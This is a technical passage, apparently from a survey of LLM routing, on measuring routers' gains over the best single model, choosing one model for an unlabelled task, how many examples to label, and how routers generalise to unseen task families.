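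The second is concordance, which Lu, Zhang and colleagues use to measure ranking. For each prompt, it is the fraction of model pairs with one right and one wrong in which the right model had the higher estimate. A tie counts as half. Suppose four models have estimates of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the middle two were right. The right model has the higher estimate in two of the four such pairs, so the concordance is 0.5. Unlike AUC, which compares different prompts for one model, concordance compares models on the same prompt, so a predictor can't raise it just by recognising which prompts are hard for every model.

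A predictor can get a high concordance just by knowing which models are strong overall. In the ten-prompt example, ranking A above B above C on every prompt gets 11 of the 14 pairs right, a concordance of 0.79, without using the prompt text. A concordance figure is therefore informative only when compared with that of a fixed ranking on the same data.

### Intervals for a router's gain

The two systems in a comparison should answer the same test prompts, and the interval should use the difference on each one. Suppose that on 5,000 prompts the router is right and the baseline wrong on 300, and the reverse happens on 250. The gain is 50 prompts, or 1.0 point. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of prompts won by each side. The standard error is

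$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.06+0.05-0.01^2}{5000}}\approx0.47\text{ points},$$

so the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points. With the same shares on only 300 prompts, it would run from about −2.8 to 4.8.

This calculation is valid if the builder chose both the router and the baseline without looking at the test labels. Otherwise, the interval has to account for how they were chosen. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab and colleagues do this for the gap in accuracy between the oracle and the best single model. They compute an interval for the oracle's accuracy and one for each model's accuracy, all wide enough that every interval contains its true value at the same time in 95% of samples. The smallest plausible gap is then the oracle's lower limit minus the highest upper limit of any model, and the largest is the oracle's upper limit minus the highest lower limit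 of any model.

On 300 science questions from ARC-Challenge, the measured gap between the best model and the oracle was 9.7 points. The ordinary interval ran from 6.6 to 13.6 points, and the corrected one was more than twice as wide, from 1.6 to 18.1. The corrected method is deliberately cautious, so a true 95% interval could be narrower. The paper also proves that choosing the best model on the test data makes the measured gap too small on average, because it inflates that model's score but not the oracle's.

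Comparing many routers creates the same problem. Holm's correction deals with it by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In one of Lu, Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, two routers differed by 0.23 points. The uncorrected interval, from 0.03 to 0.42, excluded zero, but the corrected p-value was 0.23, far from significant.

Repeating the random split doesn't replace these calculations. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues used 30 splits of the same prompts, which show how much the result depends on the split but aren't 30 independent tests. On Omni-MATH, their router seemed to beat the best single model. When they resampled prompts instead of splits, the gain was 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.5, but the corrected p-value was 0.09, and they weakened their claim.

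### Twenty-one methods with nearly the same accuracy

Lu, Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on familiar kinds of prompts. They tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks with up to six text encoders, and used validation data to choose each method's settings. The top five methods averaged between 76.79% and 77.01% across the benchmarks, with kNN in second place. None of the differences the researchers could test among these five was significant after Holm's correction.

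In the table, R2-Bench is a routing dataset with ten models. A prompt is "hard" if only a small share of the models in the pool solved it, such as three of nine. The last column is an average over 12 routers.

| Benchmark | Best router | Top-five spread | Oracle minus best router | Share of gap from hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.4% | 0.04 points | 11.3 points | 64% |
| Nine-by-30k | 68.4% | 0.07 points | 14.3 points | 65% |
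| EmbedLLM | 67.5% | 0.52 points | 30.5 points | 81% |
| R2-Bench | 82.1% | 0.23 points | 12.7 points | 68% |
| SPROUT | 86.9% | 0.21 points | 11.1 points | 53% |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper, and some differ from those in earlier versions.

The paper doesn't list the best single models' scores, but it reports that their oracle gaps range from 11.4 to 37.2 points. Subtracting the best routers' gaps from these figures gives a gain over the best single model of about 0.1 points on RouterBench and 6.7 on EmbedLLM. On RouterBench, two methods scored exactly 80.27% with several different encoders, which would happen if they sent every prompt to the same model, and that score also fits the 11.4-point gap. Similar repeated scores on the other three benchmarks suggest gains of about 1.0 point on both Nine-by-30k and R2-Bench and 2.0 on SPROUT.

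Routers with similar accuracies can still choose different models. On SPROUT, some pairs of routers chose different models on up to 70% of prompts, yet the median difference in accuracy was under 0.3 points. When two routers disagreed, usually both chosen models were right or both were wrong. In the remaining cases, each router chose the model that was right about equally often.

EquiRouter did no better than the rest, with an average accuracy of 76.79% against 76.95% for kNN. With cost included, the two performed almost the same on Nine-by-30k. This only partly tests Lai and Ye's idea, because Lu, Zhang and colleagues applied their own cost formula to EquiRouter's scores instead of limiting the candidates by budget.

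They then tested whether better training would help eight of the methods. Replacing Nine-by-30k's training prompts with Nine-by-300k's, which are thirteen times as many, raised average accuracy by 0.47 points. On its own, fine-tuning the encoder added 0.42 points, and using a larger encoder added 0.13. All three changes together added 1.24 points, bringing the average to 69.4%. kNN also reached 69.4% with the larger training set and the larger encoder, without fine-tuning.

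A gain of 1.24 points is small compared with the remaining oracle gap of 13.3 points. But if the best single model scores 67.3%, as the repeated scores suggest, better training raised the eight methods' average lead over it from about 0.8 points to 2.0.

### Other pools of models

The next table gives results from LLMRouterBench and from Shihab and colleagues, who tested eight small models on 200 to 300 prompts per task. "Recovered" is the router's gain as a share of the gap between the best single model and the oracle.

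| Test | Best single model | Best router | Oracle | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMRouterBench, small models | 68.0% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 16.6% |
| LLMRouterBench, flagship models | 66.0% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 13.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 7.6% |

In LLMRouterBench's small pool, the four leading methods beat the best single model by 2.3 to 3.9 points, while the fifth, RouterDC, scored 6.7 points below that model. With the flagship models, Avengers-Pro either gained 2.6 points over GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. The saving comes from picking the cheapest setting that reached GPT-5's accuracy on the test prompts, so the same setting might be slightly less accurate than GPT-5 on new prompts.

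OpenRouter's commercial router scored 49.7%, about 16 points below GPT-5. The router chose from its own list of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of its choices. But GPT-5 was on that list, so always choosing it would have avoided most of the gap.

Shihab and colleagues' best router, a fine-tuned encoder with one output per model, led on all four tasks, but its gains were only three to eight prompts per task. When they considered 11 policies together, eight of which always use a single model, the interval for the best policy's gain started at zero on every task. It can't start lower because one of the policies is to always use the best single model. The upper ends ranged from 12 to 21 points, so these tests are too small to rule out a useful gain. The training sets were also small, at most 240 prompts per fitted router.

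Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues also trained on small sets, of about 220 to 500 prompts, but their router had 66 models to choose from. It did worse than the best single model on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, losing about 13% of the oracle gap on GPQA. Using the best single model when the router was uncertain reduced the losses on all three, but made the results worse on Omni-MATH, where the router had recovered 8% of the gap. With many models and few labels, the highest estimate is especially likely to be too high by chance.

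### How much of the gap is task type

If most of the available gain comes from knowing the task type, a table listing one model per type could replace the router. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee argues that it does. Choosing one model per task type recovered 21 of the 29 prompts that separate the best single model from the oracle. Seven of the remaining eight were coding problems.

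Lee chose the model for each task type using the same prompts that measured the gain, with only 42 prompts per type. If all 14 models had a true accuracy of 83% on every type and made independent errors, picking the apparent best for each type would still seem to beat the apparent best overall by about 18 prompts by chance. The models' errors are probably correlated, which would shrink that number, but the 21-prompt gain clearly includes some luck. Lee's rule that an answer must be right in both runs guards against unstable responses but not against a lucky selection of prompts.

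LLMRouterBench, which used a larger set of prompts, reports a much lower share. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight scored 73.1% in the small pool, recovering 22% of the oracle gap, and 69.2% in the flagship pool, recovering 16%. The best routers came within 1.2 and 0.6 points of those scores. So choosing by task type does roughly as well as current routers, but recovers only a small part of the oracle's gain.

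The table may still be a good product. Lee also built a more cautious version that chooses the cheaper model when another model's lead is unreliable. It answered 262 of the 294 prompts correctly for 3.33 dollars, while the best single model answered 245 correctly for 7.69 dollars. The accuracy gain needs a test on new prompts, but the saving is easier to believe because it depends mainly on prices and response lengths.

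### Why routers stay far below the oracle

Lu, Zhang and colleagues argue that predictors mostly learn each model's average strength. As evidence, they compare how often routers pick each model on all prompts and on hard prompts. Each model's share hardly changes, and the strongest model dominates in both cases, even though correct answers to hard prompts are spread much more evenly across the models. The trained methods also rank models little or no better than kNN, with concordance at most 0.006 higher on any benchmark.

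This describes what the routers do, but it doesn't explain why. A predictor would behave in the same way if its input contained nothing that separated one hard prompt from another. Shihab and colleagues make that possibility precise. Let $Z$ be whatever the router sees before choosing. The highest accuracy any router could reach with it is

$$q_Z=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_m P(\text{model }m\text{ is right}\mid Z)\Big].$$

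Suppose $Z$ is only the task type, half the prompts are mathematics and half are coding, A's success rates are 90% and 50%, and B's are 60% and 70%. Then $q_Z$ is $(90\%+70\%)/2=80\%$, and more training cannot raise the success rate above that without a more informative input. The oracle could still score 95% because it uses the labels.

A builder can estimate $q_Z$ directly from the success rates for a few task types, but not for the full text of a prompt, since almost every prompt is unique. A failed router therefore shows only that one method failed to extract the information needed to predict success. In one sense the prompt always contains that information, because the prompt and the model's settings together determine the model's success probability. The practical question is whether a predictor can estimate that probability for much less than it costs to run the model.

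Text embeddings seem to be part of the problem. In LLMRouterBench, replacing a 7-billion-parameter encoder with a 23-million-parameter one lowered the best router's accuracy by only 0.9 points, so larger encoders seem to add little that a router can use. Hidden states did better than text embeddings in *LLM Router*, so at least some of the missing information is available before any candidate model answers. More data and fine-tuning helped more together than separately, so routers that use only text may be able to do somewhat better than they do now.

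Chance explains another part of the gap, and Chen's repeated responses show that the size of this part depends on the pool. Chance probably matters most on the hard prompts, which make up most of the gap in Lu, Zhang and colleagues' results. However, their majority-vote check suggests that many of the correct answers are repeatable.

A builder can test which explanation matters most for a particular pool. Collecting repeated responses to a sample of test prompts shows how much of the gap is chance. Training on a quarter, half and all of the labels shows whether more data is still helping. Comparing text embeddings with hidden states on the same split shows whether the input is limiting the router's accuracy. If none of these tests shows much room for improvement, Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the router part of a model's answer. The partial answer could reveal difficulties that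 the prompt alone doesn't, but the user then also pays for the partial answers that the router discards.

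## Choosing one model for a task that has no labels

A user may want one model for a whole batch of prompts from a new task, such as classifying 2,000 insurance letters. If the task has no labels, the user has to estimate each model's accuracy from its results on other tasks. Errors in predicting individual prompts can cancel out in this estimate, but an error shared across the whole task, such as overrating a model on legal language, biases it.

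Shnitzer and colleagues, whose early router reused benchmark results as labels, designed their method for choosing one model for a task that has no labels. They tested it in 2023 on models that newer ones have since replaced, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, but it works with any correctness matrix.

### Three scores for a batch

Shnitzer and colleagues give each model its own kNN predictor with five neighbours and run it on every prompt in the batch. The score $S_1$ is the average predicted probability of success over the batch, and $S_2$ is the share of prompts whose predicted probability is above 0.5.

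$S_1$ and $S_2$ can rank models differently. Suppose the predictor gives model A 0.6 on all ten prompts, and gives model B 0.8 on eight prompts and 0.2 on the other two. A has $S_1=0.60$ and $S_2=1.00$, while B has $S_1=0.68$ and $S_2=0.80$, so B ranks higher on $S_1$ but lower on $S_2$. The argument for $S_2$ is that probabilities are often badly calibrated on an unfamiliar task, even when they fall on the right side of 0.5.

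But $S_2$ treats every yes-or-no prediction as right. The third score corrects for this with $p$, the share of the predictor's yes-or-no predictions for that model that are right on the new task:

$$S_3=S_2\,p+(1-S_2)(1-p).$$

The first term estimates the share of prompts that the predictor expects the model to get right and that the model does get right. The second estimates the share that the model gets right even though the predictor expects it to fail. Suppose A has $S_2=0.80$ and $p=0.60$, while B has $S_2=0.70$ and $p=0.75$. Then A's corrected score is $0.48+0.08=0.56$ and B's is $0.525+0.075=0.60$, so B now ranks above A.

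Rearranging the formula shows what the correction does:

$$S_3-0.5=(2p-1)(S_2-0.5).$$

The score moves closer to 0.5 as the predictor becomes less accurate. If $p$ is the same for every model and above 0.5, $S_3$ ranks the models as $S_2$ does. The correction can therefore change which model is chosen only if the predictor is more accurate for some models than for others, or worse than a coin toss.

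The formula also assumes that predictions of success and predictions of failure are equally reliable. Suppose a predictor expects a model to succeed on 50 of 100 prompts and fail on the other 50, and the model actually succeeds on 45 of the first group and 35 of the second. The model's true accuracy is 80%. The predictor was right on 60 prompts, so $p=0.6$, but even with this exact value of $p$, $S_3$ is only 0.5.

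### Estimating the predictor's accuracy from distance

Measuring $p$ directly would require labels from the new task, so Shnitzer and colleagues estimate it from the task's distance to the training data. For each prompt in the batch, they average the cosine distances to the 19 nearest training prompts. They then average those values over the batch to get the task's distance.

To learn how accuracy falls with distance, they hold out each training dataset in turn, fit the predictors on the rest, and record the held-out dataset's distance and the share of correct predictions for each model. They repeat this after mixing varying numbers of the held-out dataset's prompts back into the training data, which adds examples at shorter distances. This produces 4,200 pairs of distance and accuracy for each model.

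The estimate of $p$ for a new task is a weighted average of those accuracies, where a pair whose distance differs from the new task's by $\Delta$ gets the weight

$$e^{-\Delta^2/(2\times0.09^2)}.$$

Suppose there were only three pairs, with distances of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 and accuracies of 75%, 65% and 55%. For a new task at distance 0.40, the weights are 0.54, 0.86 and 0.08, and the estimate of $p$ is about 0.68.

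A short distance between prompts means that the text encoder represents them similarly, but the same models won't necessarily do well on them. In the held-out-family tests by Torti and colleagues, a single training family supplied most of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, 78% on average in RouterBench and 84% in SPROUT. That family's labels were rarely the best predictors of the differences between models.

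### When to keep the best single model

As a fallback, Shnitzer and colleagues keep the best single model unless the model with the highest $S_3$ has more than a 60% chance of beating it on the batch. They estimate that chance by simulating whether each model succeeds on each prompt, with a success probability of $p$ if the model was predicted to succeed and $1-p$ if it was predicted to fail.

If A is the best single model in the example with corrected scores of 0.56 and 0.60, B has about a 54% chance of beating it with 20 prompts, so the user keeps A. The chance rises to about 70% with 100 prompts and about 97% with 1,000, so the user switches to B.

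For large batches, these chances overstate how certain the choice is, because the simulation treats $p$ as exact. In the experiments, the estimates of $p$ were off by 0.116 on average. If A's $p$ were too low by that amount, its corrected score would be 0.63 instead of 0.56, and A would be the better choice. Adding prompts to the batch reduces the simulated randomness but doesn't make $p$ more accurate.

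### The test on 29 datasets

Shnitzer and colleagues took 29 datasets from HELM, a broad collection of language model benchmarks, and 18 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They treated each dataset in turn as the new task and trained predictors on the other 28. On average, their yes-or-no predictions were right only 59% of the time.

| Way of choosing | Average accuracy | Average size of chosen model | Kept the best single model |
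|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability, $S_1$ | 0.662 | 40 billion | 17% |
| Share predicted correct, $S_2$ | 0.676 | 44 billion | 10% |
| Corrected score, $S_3$, with fallback | 0.694 | 50 billion | 48% |
| Corrected score with the true $p$ | 0.735 | 34 billion | 22% |
| Best single model, Llama 2 70B | 0.688 | 70 billion | 100% |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 0.773 | 29 billion | 21% |

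Both uncorrected scores did worse than using Llama 2 70B for everything. The corrected score did slightly better and chose smaller models on average. Knowing the true $p$ would have raised the gain from 0.6 points to 4.7, more than half of the 8.5 points available, so the main limitation is the estimate of $p$. Its average error of 0.116 is roughly what a user would get by checking a predictor on 12 labelled prompts.

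The gain of 0.006 is too small to show that the method works. The corrected score kept the best single model on 14 of the 29 datasets, so the whole gain came from the other 15. Summed over all the datasets, the gain is about 17 percentage points. Eleven of the datasets have only 40 prompts each, so each correct answer there adds 2.5 points, and seven more correct answers on those datasets would produce the whole gain.

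A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose that on a fifth of the prompts in those 15 datasets, one of the two models (the chosen one or Llama 2 70B) is right and the other is wrong. If the 15 datasets have the same mix of sizes as the full set, the standard error from sampling prompts alone is about 0.7 points, slightly more than the gain. The uncertainty about how the method would do on new tasks is larger, because it also depends on which tasks come up.

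Much of the improvement over $S_2$ may also come from the fallback rule rather than the correction. The rank correlation between the scores and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, rose only from 0.468 for $S_2$ to 0.492 for $S_3$. Some held-out tasks were similar in kind to tasks in the training data. The eleven 40-prompt datasets all come from RAFT, a set of text classification tasks, so when one was held out, the other ten were in the training data.

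### A few labelled examples

Shnitzer and colleagues then moved some labelled prompts from the new task into the training data, up to a limit of 50. Adding 5% of the task's prompts (two for the smallest datasets and 50 for the largest) raised the predictors' accuracy from 59% to 65%. Selecting with any of the three scores then led to noticeably better models. With more labelled examples, the plain average $S_1$ overtook $S_3$, probably because kNN probabilities are well calibrated when many of the neighbours come from the same task.

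They also restricted the choice to models with at most 13 billion parameters. With 2 to 40 labelled examples, depending on the dataset, the chosen small models matched Llama 2 70B. This result is more useful than the 0.006 because a model less than a fifth of the size can replace the large one. Milios and Pal also found that a few labels from the new benchmark helped on their hardest transfers, although their router chooses a model for each prompt separately.

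The outcome varied widely depending on which prompts were labelled. Shnitzer and colleagues also don't report results for the simplest alternative, which is to ignore the old benchmarks and pick the model with the highest accuracy on the labelled examples.

The method's choices were worse for tasks farther from the training data. The correlation between $S_3$ and the models' true accuracies approached 1 for close tasks but was sometimes poor for distant ones. The labelled examples explain some of this, because the comparison pools runs with and without them, and adding prompts from the task shortens its distance. An experiment on MixInstruct, a set of general instructions, avoids that problem. The method chose among 11 models for each prompt, and its choices came closer to the best possible ones as the average distance to the training prompts fell.

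### Running the candidates on the new task

Shnitzer and colleagues' scores don't require running any model on the new task. Several methods from 2026 do run the candidate models on it, which takes more computation but produces evidence about the task itself. None of the 2026 studies repeats the HELM test with current models, so they don't show whether the corrected score still works.

The method that takes the least compute doesn't require the models to write responses. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run each candidate model on a worked solution and record how well it predicts each next token. They compute 80 statistics, such as how often the solution's token is among the model's top five guesses, and use other benchmarks to learn how to combine them into a ranking. On benchmarks left out of that training, the rank correlation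 with true accuracy averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on how well the models predict ordinary web text.

Patel and colleagues used solutions from three strong open models without removing the incorrect solutions, so the method doesn't require an answer key. It does require the candidates' token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. The 18 models tested ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and ranking such a varied group is easier than choosing between models of similar ability.

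A panel of judge models can replace the answer key instead. *CoEval* (2026) gives more weight to prompts that separate the candidates and to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. On science and reasoning questions with known answers, this weighting raised the rank correlation for 13 models from 0.88 to 0.95. These models too ranged widely, from GPT-4o down to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The method can also misrank models if the judges all favour the same wrong answers.

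When labels are available but expensive, the user can choose which prompts to label. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents Select-LLM, a method that starts by collecting every candidate's response to every prompt. It then chooses to label the prompt on which the models most likely to be best disagree most. If three equally likely models give the same answer, a label can't show which is best, so the method picks a prompt where their answers differ. After each label, it raises the probability that the best model is one whose response was close to the reference answer.

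The test of Select-LLM used stored results for 156 models on 23 datasets. To find the best model every time, Select-LLM needed 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on each dataset. With few labels, however, it can be riskier than labelling examples chosen at random. On GSM8K, when Select-LLM had enough labels to find the best model 70% of the time, the worst 5% of its choices scored at least 14.4% below the best model, compared with 2.4% for the same number of random labels. When it had enough labels to find the best model 90% of the time, that gap fell to 0.6%, compared with 2.2% for random labels.

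The responses also cost money, about $220 for 1,000 prompts and 13 flagship models at 1.7 cents per response. If an expert charges $2 per label, Select-LLM has to save 110 labels to cover that cost. It can be worthwhile when labels are expensive, as with medical diagnoses, but not for a user who planned to label only 50 prompts.

*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to prompts that arrive one at a time. The method is more likely to request a label when the models' responses differ and when it is still unclear which model is best. It needed up to 72% fewer labels than the alternatives they tried. Because they score responses by similarity to a reference text, the "best" model is the one whose responses are closest to that text in wording or meaning, which may not be the one that is most often correct.

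### How much a better choice is worth

Choosing a model for each dataset may help less when the candidates are stronger. In Li and colleagues' flagship pool, picking the best model for each dataset in hindsight beats always using GPT-5 by only 3.2 points, compared with 8.5 points in the 2023 test.

GPT-5 leads or ties on seven of the ten datasets, so the whole gain from switching models comes from the other three: 18.8 points on SWE-Bench (repairs to real software), 7.3 on ArenaHard and 5.9 on SimpleQA. A method for choosing models has to switch on those three and keep GPT-5 on the rest, including $\tau^2$-Bench, where switching would lower the score by at least 16 points. The SWE-Bench gap is large enough to need checking for scoring errors.

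When several models perform about equally well, finding the best one may not be worth the effort. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, 5.4% of the labels changed between Lee's two identical runs, and seven of the 14 models, including the leader, scored within nine prompts of each other out of 294. Price and speed are better reasons to choose between such models than a difference of a few prompts.

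### How many examples to label

The number of labels needed depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. The table gives the approximate chance that the better of two models scores higher on a random sample, counting a tie as half a win. It assumes that on 20% of prompts, one model is right and the other is wrong.

| Labelled prompts | True gap of 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
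| 20 | 58% | 69% | 84% |
| 50 | 62% | 79% | 95% |
| 100 | 67% | 87% | 99% |
| 200 | 74% | 94% | over 99% |

When the gap between models is small, choosing with 50 labels often gives the wrong model, but that model is only slightly worse. Multiplying each gap by the chance of a wrong choice gives an expected loss of about 0.8, 1.1 and 0.5 points with 50 labels. The risk grows with the number of candidates.

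A reasonable procedure is therefore:

1. Hold out each past task family in turn and test whether the corrected score picks better models than the best single model. If it doesn't, use it only to suggest candidates.

2. Shortlist three to five models. Include the best single model, the models with the highest scores and a cheap one that might be good enough.

3. Draw 50 prompts at random from the batch, write the reference answers before looking at any responses, and run the shortlisted models on them. Draw 200 if a five-point difference in accuracy would matter.

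4. Combine the new labels with the old evidence. Suppose the held-out tests show that predicted gaps between two models have a standard error of 8 points. Under the table's assumption, the prediction is worth about $0.2/0.08^2\approx31$ labels. If it gives model B a lead of 4 points and 50 new labels give B a lead of 10, the combined estimate is $(31\times4+50\times10)/81\approx7.7$ points, with a standard error of about 5.

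5. Pick the leader if changing models costs nothing. If there is a reason to stay with the best single model, such as an existing contract, switch only when the lead is at least twice its standard error. From labels alone, that means a lead of about 13 points with 50 labels and 6 points with 200.

The user should decide how many prompts to label in advance, because stopping as soon as one model pulls ahead favours models that are ahead by chance. The winner's score on the labelled prompts will also tend to be too high, so anyone who needs a reliable accuracy estimate should label a separate sample.

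When a task has no labels, the corrected score deserves some trust only if it passed the held-out tests and the new task is no farther from the training data than the tasks on which it passed. For a more distant task, the best single model is the safer choice until someone has labelled the first 50 prompts.

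## Routing single prompts from unseen tasks

A router in a chat product has to choose a model for each prompt as it arrives, even if nothing in its training data resembles the task. It can't label a sample first, as a user with a batch of 2,000 letters could by labeling 50 of them before choosing a model. Good results on a random split are weak evidence that the router will choose well on unseen tasks.

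### What a random split hides

Torti and colleagues measured how much a random split lets a router rely on families it saw in training. Using the text encoder GTE-Qwen2-7B, they found that 95.5% of the 100 training prompts nearest to a RouterBench prompt came from the same family as that prompt. The share in SPROUT was 97.3%. If training prompts were picked at random, the shares would be about 30% for RouterBench and 32% for SPROUT.

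A router can therefore do well by recognising the benchmark. A simple classifier identified a prompt's family from its embedding more than 99.9% of the time. Routing each prompt to the best model for its predicted family achieved roughly three-quarters of kNN's gain over the best single model.

These gains are in utility (score minus $\lambda$ times cost in dollars), averaged over 13 values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 500. On familiar families, kNN's utility was 0.7282 on RouterBench and 0.8187 on SPROUT, compared with 0.6994 and 0.7868 for the best single model. kNN's lead disappeared when each family was held out in turn. On RouterBench, its utility fell to 0.6615, just below the best single model's 0.6618. On SPROUT, it fell to 0.7529, while the best single model scored 0.7575.

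### Three harder tests

The easiest of the harder tests holds out one benchmark at a time. LLMRouterBench's small pool has labels for three mathematics sets, AIME, MATH-500 and MathBench, so a router tested on AIME can still learn from the other two which models are good at mathematics.

Holding out a whole domain, such as mathematics, removes all three. The router has to infer the models' mathematical ability from their results on code, logic and general knowledge, which is closer to what happens when users bring a new kind of request.

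The third test uses prompts that someone else collected, or a sample of real requests, so the wording, length and mix of topics differ in ways the builder didn't plan. If the scorer or template also differs, that may cause part of any drop in performance, so the builder should score the router's choices and the best single model in the same way.

In all three tests, choosing $k$ or an encoder on a random validation split will favour settings that work on familiar prompts. For most of their methods, Torti and colleagues held out a second family for validation, so the settings also had to work on unfamiliar prompts.

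Averaging over prompts can also be misleading, because it mostly measures performance on the largest families. MMLU supplies 14,037 of the 34,771 RouterBench prompts used, and MT-Bench only 80. A builder should therefore also report each family's result.

### Why the nearest neighbours mislead

When a prompt's own family is missing, most of its neighbours come from a single other family. This can hurt routing because that family's labels are not the best predictor of which models will do better on the prompt.

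Torti and colleagues made a separate prediction from each training family and checked which one best matched the real differences in utility between models. The family with the most neighbours usually wasn't the best predictor. In RouterBench, it was best in only 7 of 91 combinations of held-out family and $\lambda$, whereas a family chosen at random would have been best in about 15. In SPROUT, it was best in 21 of 78 combinations, compared with about 16 by chance.

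The nearest neighbours of MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, came mainly from MMLU and HellaSwag, which are both multiple-choice. Those two ranked last and second to last of the six training families for predicting which models would do well on MT-Bench. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranked first. Its topics have little to do with most of the conversations, but like MT-Bench, it requires a written answer.

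### Two remedies

Torti and colleagues call their first remedy Family Adaptation. It keeps the text embedding but replaces the neighbours with a weighted average over families:

1. Calculate each model's average score and average cost in every training family.
2. Train a logistic classifier to name a prompt's family from its embedding.
3. Give the classifier a prompt from an unseen family. It can't name the right family, so it divides its probability among the ones it knows.
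4. Use those probabilities as weights to average each model's results, and pick the model with the highest utility.

In symbols, with $p(f\mid x)$ as the probability of family $f$ and $\bar r_{fm}$ and $\bar c_{fm}$ as model $m$'s average score and cost there,

$$\hat u_\lambda(x,m)=\sum_f p(f\mid x)\,(\bar r_{fm}-\lambda\,\bar c_{fm}).$$

Suppose a prompt's weights are 0.5 for a science quiz, 0.3 for mathematics and 0.2 for coding. Model A's success rates on the three are 80%, 40% and 50%, and model B's are 70%, 70% and 60%. Ignoring cost, the estimated success rate is 0.62 for A and 0.68 for B, so the router picks B. If 80 of the prompt's 100 neighbours came from the science quiz and 10 from each of the others, kNN would estimate about 0.73 for A and 0.69 for B, and pick A.

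The second remedy changes only how the prompt is represented. The router runs the prompt through the first 21 of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model. It uses the last token's hidden state, a list of 3,584 numbers, in place of the text embedding, then searches for neighbours or fits a classifier as before.

The table gives the average utility on held-out families. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

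| Method | RouterBench, text | RouterBench, hidden state | SPROUT, text | SPROUT, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, $k=100$ | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
| Family Adaptation | 0.7006 | 0.7157 | 0.7603 | 0.7767 |
| Ridge regression | 0.6796 | 0.6902 | 0.7674 | 0.7712 |
| Neural network | 0.6755 | 0.6918 | 0.7564 | 0.7667 |
| Avengers-Pro | 0.6662 | 0.6581 | 0.7439 | 0.7714 |
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.6618 | 0.7575 | 0.7575 |

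Hidden states helped every method except Avengers-Pro on RouterBench. The choice of layer 21 drew on earlier experiments with RouterBench labels, but kNN with hidden states beat its text version at all 14 layers from 15 to 28 on both benchmarks, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gain. With the same encoder, SharedTrunkNet, the more elaborate network for hidden states, scored 0.6949 on RouterBench and 0.7829 on SPROUT, which was worse than the simple methods on one benchmark and better on the other.

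Most of the average gain comes from one family in each benchmark. GSM8K accounts for about 88% of kNN's improvement on RouterBench, and OpenHermes, a set of general instructions, for about 90% on SPROUT. On MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning puzzles, hidden states made the results worse.

The published intervals are narrow because they cover only the sampling of prompts within these families, but a builder wants to know how much kNN will help on a new family. If we treat RouterBench's seven families as a sample of possible tasks, kNN's average gain per family is 0.062, with a rough 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.14. For SPROUT's six families, the average gain is 0.018, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.06. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because 11 of the 13 families improved, and at least that many would improve only about 1% of the time if gains and losses were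 equally likely.

The baseline is also weaker than it looks. For each $\lambda$, Torti and colleagues chose the best single model on the training families, as a fair test requires, but that model was often poor value on the held-out family. In their random-split test, where the choice drew on every family, one model per $\lambda$ scored 0.6994 on RouterBench and 0.7868 on SPROUT. The RouterBench score is about the same as hidden-state kNN's 0.7007 on held-out families, and the SPROUT score is higher than any router's on held-out families. Knowing which single model suits the new tasks would have helped about as much as using the better representation.

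### Answer format and cost

The hidden states grouped prompts partly by the kind of answer they required. Torti and colleagues divided the families into multiple-choice and free-form. With text embeddings, 76% of a held-out prompt's neighbours shared its format in RouterBench and 59% in SPROUT. With hidden states, the shares were 99.9% and 90%.

As a control, they kept the text embeddings but let kNN use only training prompts whose format matched the test prompt's. Its utility rose to 0.6974 on RouterBench and 0.7584 on SPROUT, closing 92% and 27% of the gap to hidden states. The restriction also changed which families supplied neighbours, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of format. Still, the restriction is an easy improvement, since a router can usually detect whether a prompt lists answer options.

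Format could matter because it affects cost. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, while a mathematics problem may need a page of working. If the neighbours of a GSM8K prompt come mainly from MMLU, as they did with text embeddings, the router may expect every model to answer cheaply. Torti and colleagues didn't measure response length separately, but they did test score and cost estimates separately, by combining the two kinds of embedding:

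| Score estimates from | Cost estimates from | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Hidden states | Text | 0.6754 | 0.7709 |
| Text | Hidden states | 0.6965 | 0.7560 |
| Hidden states | Hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

On RouterBench, better cost estimates alone produced about 90% of the gain. On SPROUT, almost all of the gain came from better score estimates, and the cost estimates had slightly larger errors than before.

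Even the better score estimates mostly reflected how hard a prompt is for all the models. Using hidden states reduced their squared error by 14% on RouterBench and 22% on SPROUT. The reductions were only 6% and 2% once each prompt's average across models was subtracted, which leaves just the differences between models that matter for choosing one.

### When only accuracy matters

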